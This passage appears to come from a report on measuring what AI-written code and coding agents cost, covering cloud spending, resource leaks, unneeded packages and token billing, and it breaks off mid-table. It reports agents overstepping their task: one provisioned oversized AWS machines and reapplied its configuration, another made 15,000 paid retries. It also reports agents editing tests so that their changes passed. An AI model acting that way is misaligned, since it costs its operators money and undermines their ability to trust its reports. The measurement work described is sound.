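The tool's main gap for judging AI-written code is that the user has to enter how many database reads each request causes. That number depends on the application code, which is where the waste may be. If a model writes a function that fetches the same record five times instead of once, the configuration file stays the same. A tester could run the function against a stand-in database that counts reads, then enter that count in the tool.

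### When the agent spends the money itself

Code that uses paid services costs money when someone runs it, and a reviewer can inspect it first. An agent with access to a cloud account can spend money while it works, before anyone reviews its code. This spending is separate from the cost of running the agent's model.

The best-documented case took place in May 2026 on DN42, a hobby network where people practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) describes an agent that asked to join so that it could index the network, and mentioned that its AWS key would expire the following week. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent set up five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan the network "at 20 Gbps with redundancy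 and fail-over capacity". It then applied its CloudFormation file repeatedly, duplicating the set-up each time.

The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

The total is an imperfect measure of the agent's carelessness, because the operator had given it full access to the account and a deadline, and some of the network's members set out to make the episode expensive. The blog post *an ai agent burned 6531 on aws to scan* (2026) quotes Lan Tian describing "a silent consensus" to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources. The choice of five large machines is better evidence, since InfoQ reports that the agent decided on them itself. But the agent may have misjudged what the scan needed rather than ignored the price.

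The incident also combines spending from the code the agent wrote with spending from its actions. A tester could have calculated in advance what applying the agent's configuration file once would cost, but inspecting the file would not have revealed that the agent would apply it repeatedly. To catch that, a test has to log what the agent does with its cloud access.

Invoices are a poor substitute for such a log. AWS later reduced the DN42 bill to $1,894, so a measure based on the final payment would understate the original charge by 71%. According to InfoQ, AWS cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, whereas its activity log records a machine launch within minutes. An agent that checked its spending during the day might have seen almost none of the charges, although it could have looked up the prices beforehand.

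An agent can also retry without limit in its own work, rather than in a program it writes. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial company had an agent reconcile its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted entry, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. This is the same problem as the odd support ticket, on a larger scale.

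Bills from stolen keys belong in neither category. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them to call Claude models, and the agency received a $14,000 charge for one day. Its own chatbot was supposed to cost less than $100. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 a day from such thefts. If a model wrote the code that exposed the key, that is a security fault. Counting the thief's calls as part of the program's running cost would distort the measure.

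### The missing measurements of AI-written code

There is very little direct evidence on how much AI-written code spends on paid services. The closest benchmarks test whether model-written cloud configurations work. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) has models extend existing configurations and scores the results with automatic tests. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) covers 58 AWS services and focuses on whether the provider can build what the configuration describes. A configuration can pass that check even if it reserves a machine ten times larger than needed.

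Palavalli and Santolucito (2024), in *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*, had a model write 165 CloudFormation files and used an automatic checker to count the errors and warnings. They point out that an empty file always passes such a check. An empty file would also cost nothing to run, so here too testers have to check correctness before cost.

Adding a cost measure to these benchmarks looks feasible. The code in *SWE-InfraBench* produces CloudFormation files without building anything in the cloud, and Qiao and colleagues' tool reads such files. The benchmark would need to state a usage volume for each task, and the tool would need to support more services.

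A comparison with human developers would also be useful, and there is a partial precedent. In *Mining for Cost Awareness in the Infrastructure as Code Artifacts*, Feitosa, Penca and colleagues (2023) searched 152,735 projects that use Terraform, another format for cloud configurations, for words such as "cheap", "bill" and "expensive" in the messages that developers attach to their changes. After reading the results by hand, they kept 538 relevant changes from 434 projects, about 0.3% of the projects searched. Some developers chose cheaper services, and others cut the bill in other ways.

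Developers often save money without writing about it, so the low share does not mean that the others ignored cost. The same search on agents' changes would overstate their attention to cost, because an agent that writes long messages has more chances to mention it, even if it reserves the same machines as before. A fairer comparison would price the configuration before and after each change, and use the messages only to find out why the price changed.

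## Closing files, connections and machines after use

The cost of running a program also depends on how long it keeps the resources it uses. A cloud machine costs money until someone stops it. Open files, database connections and locks have no hourly price, but a program can hold only a limited number at once and usually fails when it runs out.

### Leaks and other leftovers

A resource leak occurs when a program acquires something that it should give back and, on at least one path through the code, never does. This Python function has one:

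```python
def read_total(path):
    f = open(path)
    total = int(f.readline())
    f.close()
    return total
```

If the first line of the file is not a number, `int` raises an error, the function stops, and `close` never runs. Python's `with` statement closes the file however the block ends, and makes the function shorter:

```python
def read_total(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return int(f.readline())
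```

Three other problems resemble leaks but cost different things, and a tester has to look for them in different places.

| Problem | Example | Cost | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource leak | A file that stays open after an error | Eventually, failure | The code, or the running program |
| Late release | A connection that the program holds while it waits for something else | Fewer requests served | How long the program holds each resource |
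| Leftover file | A scratch script in the project folder | Disk space and maintainers' time | The folder, before and after the session |
| Leftover process or machine | A test server that nobody stops | Memory, or an hourly charge | The list of processes, or the cloud account |

Releasing a resource late can waste capacity even if the program eventually closes everything. Suppose a server has 20 database connections, and each request needs one for 0.05 seconds. The server can handle 20 / 0.05 = 400 requests a second. If the code keeps the connection for five seconds while it waits for a language model's answer, the limit falls to 20 / 5 = 4 requests a second, but a leak detector would not report a problem because every connection is eventually closed.

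### Reading the code or running it

Static analysis examines source code without running it. To find leaks, a static tool looks for calls that acquire a resource, follows each path the program could take from there, and reports any path that doesn't release the resource.

A static tool needs a list of the calls that open and close each resource, and it misses leaks of anything not on the list. *Boosting Static Resource Leak Detection via LLM-based Resource-Oriented Intention Inference* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a leaked web connection in an Android app that eight detectors missed because none had that type of connection on its list. Static tools also raise false alarms on paths where nothing is open. Many recognise a test for an empty variable, but not a call such as `isClosed()` that serves the same purpose.

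Wang and colleagues had a language model identify the acquiring and releasing calls, then checked the paths in the usual way. Their method found 62.5% of 784 known Java leaks, with a false-alarm rate of 19.5%. The best of three industrial detectors found 149 fewer leaks, or about 43% of the total. An ordinary static tool may therefore miss more than half of the leaks, and a model that often uses unusual libraries will appear to leak less than it does.

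The other approach is to run the code many times and count its open handles. A handle is the reference that the operating system gives a program for each file or connection it opens. If the program has H₀ handles open after a warm-up and H₁ after N more calls, it leaks

(H₁ − H₀) / N

handles per call. A rise from 12 handles to 1,012 over 1,000 calls means one leak per call. The warm-up matters because many programs open a few connections at the start and keep them for reuse, so their count rises at first and then levels off.

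Counting handles needs no list of matching calls, but it finds leaks only on the paths that the test inputs reach. A tester who gives `read_total` only valid files will never trigger the leak. The two methods can also disagree. Standard Python closes a file automatically once nothing in the program refers to it, so the handle count may stay flat even on bad files, although a static rule would flag the function. C doesn't close files this way, so the same mistake would leave one more file open with each bad file.

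### Leak counts for model-written code

Researchers first noticed unclosed resources in model-written code while looking for security flaws. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, gave GPT-3.5 security-related Java questions from Stack Overflow and compared 108 of its snippets with 108 from human answers. A static analysis tool reported 37 cases of improper resource release in the model's code and 29 in the human code, not a significant difference. The problem remains a minor topic in security research. Basic and Giaretta (2024), in *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, list the flaws that 21 studies found in model-written code, and only two of those studies list a failure to release resources.

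Sonar, which sells the static analyser SonarQube, has published data from running it on five models' answers to 4,442 Java tasks (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025, *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*). The rule on unclosed resources fired 54 times for Claude Sonnet 4, 50 times for Llama 3.2 90B and 25 times for GPT-4o.

Claude Sonnet 4 has the most findings on that count, but it also wrote the most code, at 370,816 lines compared with 209,994 for GPT-4o and 196,927 for Llama. Per million lines, Llama had 254 findings, Sonnet 4 had 146 and GPT-4o had 119. Even Sonnet 4's total is only about one finding per 82 tasks.

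For newer models, Sonar publishes leaks per million lines of code. *New data on code quality* (Sarkar, 2026) reports 195 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 51 for GPT-5.1 High, the highest and lowest rates among five models. The table estimates how many leaks each of seven models produced on roughly 4,440 tasks by multiplying its rate by the number of lines it wrote. The figures come from that article, *Claude Opus 4.7* (Sarkar), *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* (Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar), and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5 (Sonar, 2026).

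| Model | Lines written | Leaks per million lines | Approximate leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 High | 974,379 | 86 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 639,465 | 84 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 336,283 | 131 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 391,456 | 97 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702,720 | 74 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750,198 | 55 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 916,813 | 63 | 58 |

The models rank very differently in the two leak columns. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest rate per line but the third-lowest total, because it wrote so little code. Claude Opus 5 has the second-lowest rate and the second-highest total. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, leaks per line fell by 35% while total leaks rose by about half. Sonar warns that dividing by lines makes a model look better if it writes more code than the task needs.

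The totals are also small enough for chance to matter. The gap of 11 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily disappear in another run. The models ran at different reasoning settings, and Sonar has updated its leaderboard since some of the articles appeared, so it is safer to compare models within one article than across articles.

Most of the code behind these figures was never run. According to Sonar's *Evaluation Pipeline*, only two of its three benchmarks come with tests, and the third, which has none, supplies about 3,900 of the tasks. The leak figures therefore include code that may not work.

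### The share of resources released

Neither the count nor the rate per line takes into account how many resources the code opened. A model that reads its settings from a file has one more chance to leak than a model that writes the settings into the program. A better measure is the release rate:

release rate = acquisitions released on every path / all acquisitions

An acquisition here is a place in the code that opens a resource. Suppose Program A has 400 lines and 20 acquisitions, and releases the resource on every path for 18 of them. Program B has 1,000 lines and two acquisitions, one of which can leak.

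| | Leaks | Leaks per 1,000 lines | Release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 2 | 5 | 18/20 = 90% |
| Program B | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 50% |

Program B has fewer leaks and far fewer per line, but it fails to release half of what it opens. If B's code were spread over 2,000 lines, its leaks per line would halve, while its release rate would stay at 50%. Two acquisitions are too few to judge a model by, so a tester should add up acquisitions over many tasks. Code that opens nothing should get no score, because scoring it 100% would reward models for avoiding files.

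Sonar's articles do not give the number of resources each model opened, so it is unclear whether Opus 5 releases a larger or smaller share of them than Opus 4.8. Suppose Opus 4.8 opened 1,000 resources and leaked 38, a release rate of 96.2%. If Opus 5 opened 2,300, in line with its longer code, its 58 leaks would give it a better rate of 97.5%. If it also opened 1,000, its rate would be worse, at 94.2%.

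A function may correctly return an open file for its caller to close, so a checker that measures the release rate has to follow the file into the calling code. The release rate also needs to be paired with a running-time test, because a program that opens and closes a new database connection for each of a million records scores 100% but wastes a lot of time.

### One unclosed file in a script and in a server

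Suppose two programs both leave a file open, and both are written in a language that doesn't close files automatically. One is a script that reads the file, prints a total and exits within a second. The operating system closes the file when the script exits, so the leak does no harm.

The other program is a web server that opens the file on every request. A common default on Linux allows a process 1,024 open handles. If the server needs 24 for itself and handles ten requests a second, it runs out after

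(1,024 − 24) / 10 = 100 seconds.

After that it can't open files or accept new connections until someone restarts it. If only one request in a hundred runs the leaking code, the server lasts 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, which is long enough to pass a ten-minute test.

The release rate is 0% for both programs, and a static rule would flag both. To estimate cost, a tester has to run the code at its expected workload and measure how fast open handles accumulate. The release rate is still useful for describing a model's habits, which matter because a script may later become part of a server. But a leak in a short-lived script is weak evidence of carelessness about cost.

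### What agents leave behind

An agent can write tidy code and still leave behind files, running processes and cloud machines that the user doesn't need. To measure this, a tester can list all three before and after a session, then count what was added, leaving out anything the task required. A web server that is still running, for example, may be what the user asked for.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that an agent's performance depends on the harness as well as the model. So a tester who wants to know whether an agent closes files, connections and machines without being asked should first make sure that the harness's instructions don't tell it to.

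Some benchmarks cannot detect leftover processes. Gupta and colleagues used tests based on software projects, in which the system copies the agent's file changes into a fresh environment and checks them there. A server the agent forgot to stop stays in the old environment and doesn't affect the score. Terminal-Bench-2, which they also used, checks the work in the environment where the agent did it, so it would be easier to adapt to count leftover processes.

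Agents can also clean up too much. *RepoClean* (2026) tests whether agents can remove obsolete code from a project, a different kind of leftover because it predates the agent's work. In one task, the model Kimi deleted an interface that the project still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that it was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's own tests broke. All seven models broke previously passing tests, in 115 runs altogether. A measure that only counts what remains would reward such deletions, so the tester also has to check that everything the project needs is still there.

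### Habit or concern

Python tutorials teach `with` as the normal way to open a file, and Java has an equivalent called try-with-resources. As with the dictionary version of the duplicate finder, a model may use them out of habit, without considering the resources an open file uses.

Leaks are also ambiguous evidence of carelessness. Sabra and colleagues suggest that models leak resources because a resource may pass through many calls between opening and closing, which makes it hard to track. If so, the leaks would reflect a limit on ability, and they should be more common where one function opens a resource and another should close it. Sonar's totals don't separate those cases from simple ones.

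To tell habit from concern, a tester needs a task in which the usual pattern is sometimes the expensive choice. Suppose an invented library connects to a paid service. Opening a session costs $0.02, and an open session costs $0.01 a minute. The program processes batches of records with a 30-minute wait after each. It could keep one session open throughout:

```python
with open_session() as s:
    for batch in batches:
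        s.process(batch)
        wait_for_next_batch()
```

Or it could open a new session for each batch:

```python
for batch in batches:
    with open_session() as s:
        s.process(batch)
    wait_for_next_batch()
```

At these prices, keeping the session open during a wait costs $0.30 and reopening it costs $0.02, so the program that opens a session for each batch is cheaper. The two options would cost the same if the wait were two minutes. If the tester changes the documentation so that open sessions are free, the single session becomes cheaper, because it avoids paying $0.02 for each batch.

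Both programs have four lines, use `with` and release everything they open, so neither length nor the release rate distinguishes them. A model that takes cost into account should switch versions between the two price lists rather than write the same one out of habit. It may also fail to switch because it miscalculated the costs, so the tester should separately ask it which version is cheaper.

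## Packages the code does not need

The program in the session-pricing example had to use the library because it was the only way to reach the service. Often a package is optional, as in the duplicate finder, which could load pandas, a large data-analysis package, but would work just as well with a dictionary.

A dependency is outside code that a project relies on, usually a package from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The project lists its packages in a file called a manifest. A package manager reads the manifest and installs those packages, along with any others they need.

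### What a package costs

Packages take up disk space and have to be installed wherever the program runs. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) measured 39 popular Python packages together with their dependencies. The median took up 700 kilobytes, which costs almost nothing to store, while Amazon's boto3 took up 24.6 megabytes.

Loading a package also takes time every time a program starts. This matters most for serverless functions, small programs that a cloud provider starts on demand and bills by running time. *Reducing Cold-Start Latency in Serverless Applications via Dynamic Slicing* (2026) cites a measurement in which start-up work made up 53.8% of the billed time for the median Python function. *Efficient Serverless Cold Start* (2025) examined one program in which an unneeded drawing module caused a 37% overhead in start-up time.

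The added cost can still be small. If a package adds 50 milliseconds to each start and the provider charges $0.0000167 a second, ten million starts a year add 500,000 seconds, or $8.35. The users' waiting time may matter more than the bill.

Updates cost more because they take people's time as well as machine time. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) describes a study of 1,487 projects using npm packages, in which over 55% of the automatic build time spent on dependency updates went to unused packages. An agent can add to this work by choosing an old version of a package from the start. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42 of 146 runs, but 30 of those 42 involved GitHub Actions, a service for automating builds, and none involved PyPI or npm.

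Each package also needs a security review, because whoever controls it can put code into the project. The 39 packages in Ding and Stevens's comparison bring in code from 128 maintainer accounts. Hoyt (2026) points out in *Every dependency you add is a supply chain attack waiting to happen* that even a package used only during development can steal credentials if an attacker takes it over.

### Declared, installed and loaded

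Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, distinguish three sets of packages:

- D₁, the packages that the agent declares in its first manifest
- D₂, the packages that the package manager has installed once the program works
- D₃, the packages that the program loads during a test run

They compare these sets with several measures, including:

phantom rate = |D₁ \ D₃| / |D₁|

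bloat rate = |D₂ \ D₃| / |D₂|

inflation ratio = |D₂| / |D₁|

The vertical bars mean the number of packages in a set, and D₁ \ D₃ means the packages in D₁ that are not in D₃. The phantom rate is the share of declared packages that the program never loads, and the bloat rate is the share of installed packages that it never loads.

If a manifest declares only pandas, the package manager also installs numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six. That makes one declared package and six installed ones, an inflation ratio of 6. The other two rates depend on what the program loads. Suppose it loads everything except tzdata:

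| Project | Declared | Installed | Loaded | Phantom rate | Bloat rate | Inflation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares pandas and uses it | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 6 |
| Declares pandas but never loads it | 1 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Uses pandas and declares all six packages | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17% | 17% | 1 |

The project in the top row could be the duplicate finder. Its phantom rate is zero because it loads pandas, even though it could work without it. The phantom rate detects packages that a program doesn't use, but not packages it uses without needing them.

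The top and bottom rows have the same six packages on disk, but the bottom row has a longer manifest. Listing the extra packages lowers the inflation ratio from 6 to 1 and raises the phantom rate from 0% to 17%, but does not change the cost. All three measures count a tiny package the same as a huge one, so to estimate cost, a tester should report the size of the installed packages and the time they take to load.

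### Fifty tasks in four languages

Vangala and Malik gave 50 tasks, such as resizing images or converting XML files to JSON, to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist. Each agent wrote a project for every task in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, for 600 projects in total. Claude Code then did all the tasks twice more, bringing the total to 1,000. The projects ran in a clean environment with little installed beyond the language itself, and the agents had up to ten attempts to repair a failure. Vangala and Malik logged the files each program opened to see which packages it loaded.

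| Language | Phantom rate | Average inflation ratio | Average overlap between Claude's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | about 5% | 2.06 | 11% |
| Java | about 5% | 3.97 | 14% |
| JavaScript | about 49% | 11.40 | 7% |
| C++ | unreliable | about 1 | 9% |

The overlap is the number of packages that two manifests share, divided by the number that appear in either.

The C++ phantom rate is unreliable because many C++ libraries become part of the program when it is compiled, so there is no separate file to open. One of them, nlohmann_json, accounts for 65 of the apparent phantoms. The inflation ratio is also uninformative for C++ because the usual C++ build tool does not normally fetch further packages.

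The JavaScript average combines very different results from different agents. Claude's programs loaded an average of 93% of the packages they declared, compared with 21% for Codex and 4% for Gemini. Yargs, a package for reading command-line options, was a phantom 46 times, while the next most common was a phantom only eight times, so yargs alone may account for much of the 49%.

JavaScript projects written by people also declare many packages they don't use. *Not All Dependencies are Equal* (2022) examined 100 npm projects and found that 510 of their 863 declared runtime packages (59%) were not used in production. It checked which packages ended up in the finished product rather than tracing the code as it ran, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

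*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, an earlier study by the same group (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025), reported 13.5 times as many runtime packages as declared ones. For JavaScript and Java, however, the study took the "runtime" packages from the package manager's list, so the figure is closer to an inflation ratio than to a count of the packages the programs loaded.

Claude's three runs never produced the same list of packages for any task in any language. Three empty lists would have counted as agreement, so at least one run used a package for every task. The prompt may explain part of the variation. Claude had to list indirect dependencies too, and the runs may have differed in how many they included.

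### Packages in 91.8% of tasks that needed none

Vangala and Malik also marked the tasks that each language's standard library, the code that comes with the language, could solve on its own. On these tasks they calculated

unnecessary-dependency rate = tasks with at least one declared package / all marked tasks.

Claude's rate averaged 91.8% across the four languages. It was 100% in C++ and at least 84% in each of the others. The phantom rate excludes most of this excess in Python, where Claude's programs loaded 99% of the packages they declared.

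The prompt may have raised the figure, because its request for a dependency file "with all dependencies (direct and transitive) pinned to exact versions" could suggest that the file should contain something. Vangala and Malik planned a version without this request but did not use it in the 600 main runs. They regard their error rates as lower bounds because the prompt was so explicit, but the explicit request could have led to more unnecessary packages. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since Codex received the same one and added far fewer unnecessary packages in Python and JavaScript.

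Sharma and colleagues provide a partial check, because they built each task around a popular package but their prompts didn't mention dependencies or a manifest. Claude Opus 5.5 declared the expected package in 21 of 30 PyPI runs and 9 of 30 npm runs, and declared no packages in the rest. This suggests that whether Claude adds packages depends partly on how a task is worded. But the tasks differed and the model may have been newer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt. Doing so would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without the request for a dependency file.

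The rate also ignores how many packages an agent adds and how large they are. Out of 100 tasks, an agent that adds one small package to each of 92 scores 92%, while an agent that adds 20 packages to each of 50 scores only 50%, despite adding 1,000 packages in total. A package can be as small as one short function, like the npm package escape-string-regexp described in *Surviving Software Dependencies* (Cox, 2019).

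*On the Impact of Micro-Packages* (2017) compared how long npm packages took to fetch, install and load, and found no significant difference between very small packages and the rest. Some of the very small packages had little code of their own but depended on large libraries. Counting small packages is therefore reasonable, but an evaluation should report the number of packages and their installed size alongside the rate.

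Tracing has limits too, although they don't affect the 91.8%, which depends only on the manifest. A trace covers a single run, so if a program uses one library for its `--matrix` option and another for `--json`, a test of `--matrix` will make the JSON library look like a phantom. Testers can avoid this by tracing runs that cover all the options. C++ libraries that leave no trace also inflate the phantom rate. Leaving C++ out of the unnecessary-dependency rate would lower Claude's average only to about 89%.

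The meaning of "could solve" is a bigger uncertainty. Vangala and Malik decided in advance which tasks qualified, but did not report how many there were. A task can be solvable with the standard library and still require a lot of extra code.

### What agents add in real projects

Most evidence from real projects comes from pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) analysed 117,062 dependency changes to prepare for DepDec-Bench, a planned test of how agents choose packages. Agents made 53,277 of these changes, of which 45% added a package, 29.5% removed one and 25.5% changed a version.

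Agents added or updated 37,574 packages in 33,596 pull requests, or about 1.1 per request. Humans added or updated 40,110 packages in 6,618 pull requests, or about 6.1 per request. The humans may have been doing larger or different jobs, so the difference doesn't show that agents are more restrained. Singla and colleagues also say that they cannot tell from the data whether an added package was necessary.

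*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 of the agents' pull requests from the same collection. Of these, 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency, most often a tool for testing or development.

The two studies differ widely in how many packages agents added. Singla and colleagues' percentages work out to about 24,000 additions, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Twist and Zhang covered fewer languages and ignored lock files, which are automatically generated lists of installed packages, but it is unclear whether this explains an elevenfold gap. They found new packages in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript requests, which seems low for languages whose developers use so many packages.

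Neither study shows an excess like the one Vangala and Malik found, but neither rules one out. An existing project usually has most of the packages it needs, whereas Vangala and Malik's agents started from scratch. Twist and Zhang note that a few requests that created new projects account for much of the variety in added packages. They also suggest that agents may add few packages because they have trouble installing them, in which case the low rate would reflect limited ability rather than restraint.

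### One package or 200 lines

Suppose a program should retry failed web requests, waiting longer each time. An agent can load tenacity, a popular Python package for this, or write about 200 lines itself. At ten tokens a line, the measures look like this:

| | Package | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 3 | 200 |
| Output tokens | 30 | 2,000 |
| Packages declared | 1 | 0 |
| Phantom rate | 0% | 0% |
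| Counts as an unnecessary dependency | Yes | No |

A model that tends to write short code would use the package and score badly on dependencies. So brevity can't explain a good score here, but a habit of writing a lot of code could.

Generating 2,000 tokens of code to replace a package costs five cents at $25 per million output tokens, so maintenance matters more. Suppose the package needs four 20-minute updates a year, or 80 minutes in total, while the generated code takes two hours to review at the start and 90 minutes to fix whenever someone finds a fault. With one fault every two years, the generated code saves 35 minutes a year and makes up for the initial review after about three and a half years. With one fault a year, it never makes up that time. For a script that someone will delete next week, the package takes less time.

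With help from language models, Ding and Stevens wrote replacements for popular Python packages using only the standard library. Of 44 replacements, 19 were more than twice as fast as the originals, 11 were within a factor of two of the original speed, and six were less than half as fast. The result for the other eight depended on the operation. The replacements were also much smaller, with a median of 31 kilobytes, and typically loaded 2.2 times faster.

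The slow replacements were for packages that do their heaviest computation in compiled code, which runs much faster than ordinary Python. The replacement for Pillow, a package that reads and writes PNG images, took 7 to 45 times as long as the original. If Pillow needs 10 milliseconds for an image and the replacement needs 200, a service that handles a million images a day uses almost 53 extra hours of processor time daily. Encryption written purely in Python was at least 300 times slower. One example task for DepDec-Bench involves checking a digital signature, and Singla and colleagues count home-made cryptography as a failure there because it is unsafe.

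Replacing a package can also change how the program behaves. Ding and Stevens's version of tenacity added much less delay to each call than the original, but passed only 7 of 36 tests withheld from the model while it wrote the code. They attribute the failures to the specification, which left details such as parameter names open, so the replacement handled them differently. Code written for tenacity might therefore not work with the replacement.

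An agent can reduce the number of declared packages without saving anyone much work. In *Agentic Dependency Transformations* (Kitada, Higo and Kula, 2026), an agent using GPT-5.4 removed all 64 dependencies it had listed for Flask, a Python tool for building websites, across two experiments. Twelve disappeared as a side effect of removing another package. Of the other 52, the agent rewrote the necessary functions in only 13 cases. In another 13, it copied the package's source code into the project, where maintainers have to apply any later fixes themselves. In 17, it removed or simplified the feature or tool that used the package. All of these removals would count equally if measured by the number of declared packages.

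The agent also edited tests in 57 of the 64 removals, so passing those tests doesn't show that Flask still behaved as before. The two experiments took 3.97 and 1.40 hours, and the package count doesn't include that time either.

Agents also write code that the project already contains. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, had agents extend real Python projects in five successive steps. By the last step, 50.8% of the task series contained a rewritten version of an existing function, although the share of tests passed had barely changed. The agents had read nearly all of their own earlier functions that they could have reused, so a failure to find these functions doesn't explain why they rewrote them. An agent that does this may add few packages and still leave maintainers with more code to fix.

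Singla and colleagues plan to include pairs of tasks in DepDec-Bench that differ only in whether a suitable package is already in the project. If it is, using it adds nothing to install, so writing 200 lines of code instead is hard to justify. If it isn't, the better choice depends on the trade-offs above. An agent that always imports a package or always writes its own code would do the same thing in both tasks.

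## The agent's own tokens and tool calls

An agent has to search a project to find out whether it already has a suitable package, and that search costs money. A session log records how many tokens and tool calls the agent used, what the provider charged and whether the task succeeded. Tokens and tool calls are the easiest to count, but neither correlates closely with the amount charged.

### How the bill adds up

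A turn is one request to the model and the model's reply. On every turn, the harness resends its instructions and tool descriptions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and the output of every tool call. Prompt caching makes the repeated part much cheaper because the provider stores the results of processing it.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, split the bill for a session into four parts:

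C = U × p_in + 1.25 × W × p_in + 0.1 × R × p_in + O × p_out.

U is the input that bypasses the cache, W is the input that the provider writes to the cache, R is the input that it reads back, and O is the model's output. One token of ordinary input costs p_in, and one token of output costs p_out. The factors 1.25 and 0.1 come from Anthropic's price list for a cache that lasts five minutes.

Suppose an agent repairs the slow duplicate finder in four turns. The model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, as in the support-ticket example, and all the input goes through the cache.

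| Turn | Written to cache | Read from cache | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks to open the file | 16,000 | 0 | 400 | 11.0¢ |
| 2. Edits the code | 6,000 | 16,000 | 600 | 6.1¢ |
| 3. Runs the tests | 1,000 | 22,000 | 200 | 2.2¢ |
| 4. Reports the result | 2,000 | 23,000 | 300 | 3.2¢ |
| Total | 25,000 | 61,000 | 1,500 | 22.4¢ |

Cache reads make up 70% of the tokens in this session but only 14% of the bill. Output makes up less than 2% of the tokens and 17% of the bill. Without caching, the session would cost 46.8 cents.

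A token costs more the earlier it enters the conversation, because the model reads it again on every later turn. A token that is reread on N later turns costs (1.25 + 0.1N) × p_in in total, where p_in is the ordinary input price. Weinberger and Hozez studied sessions that averaged about 4.5 turns, so a token added on the first turn cost about 1.60 times the ordinary price, and one added on the last turn cost 1.25 times. In a 50-turn session, a first-turn token would cost 6.15 times the ordinary price. Opening a 10,000-token file would add 31 cents to the bill on the first turn of that session and 6 cents on the last.

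Repeated reading also makes long sessions disproportionately expensive. If a session starts with 16,000 tokens and each later turn adds 1,000, the agent reads about 2 million tokens from the cache over 50 turns and 6.4 million over 100.

The bill can change even when the token count stays the same. Suppose the tests in the four-turn session take six minutes, so the cache expires before the last turn. The provider then writes 23,000 tokens to the cache again instead of reading them. The session still processes 87,500 tokens, but its cost rises 59%, from 22.4 to 35.6 cents.

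The formula also has to match the provider's pricing. When Bai and colleagues ran their study, OpenAI charged nothing extra for cache writes with GPT-5, and output cost eight times as much as ordinary input. Even with the right prices, the formula can miss part of the bill. It was typically within 1% of the actual charge for a run with each of the three models Weinberger and Hozez tested, but it left 8.7% of the total charges unexplained. Part of that was probably for reasoning text that Claude Haiku 4.5's usage figures left out. A tester should therefore record the provider's charge and use the formula to explain it.

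### Fewer tokens, higher bills

A coding agent's total token count consists mostly of cache reads, which are the cheapest tokens. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that they made up 96% to 98% of the tokens Claude Code used on three sets of software repairs. The paper compares several ways to reduce token use. In its own method, also called FlowPlan, the agent plans a repair on a diagram of how the function runs, then checks the edit against the plan. Another method, AgentDiet, has a second model shorten the conversation as it grows.

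Sepidband and colleagues compare token counts rather than costs, but they give enough detail to estimate the costs. The table shows these estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 218 issues from real Python projects, using the formula and an output price of five times the input price.

| Method | Tokens compared with the ordinary agent | Estimated bill compared with the ordinary agent | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
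| Ordinary agent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 61.0% |
| FlowPlan | 0.32 | 0.49 | 58.7% |
| AgentDiet | 0.79 | 1.87 | 58.3% |

FlowPlan cuts cost by about half and token use by about two thirds. AgentDiet uses 21% fewer tokens, but its estimated cost is 87% higher, mainly because output per issue rises from 12,000 to 72,300 tokens. The increase would be smaller if the second model were cheaper than Haiku.

Weinberger and Hozez tested the relationship directly with 2,848 analysed runs of Claude Code, divided equally among four set-ups. Each set-up did the same 103 tasks in random order, starting from identical copies of the code. The first was ordinary Claude Code. The second added RTK, which shortens command output before the model reads it. The third used RTK-ML, an extended version of RTK that also ranks search results and passes on a condensed selection. The fourth used Headroom, a program that intercepts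 the agent's requests to the provider and rewrites them.

| Set-up | Change in tool-output tokens | Change in bill | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
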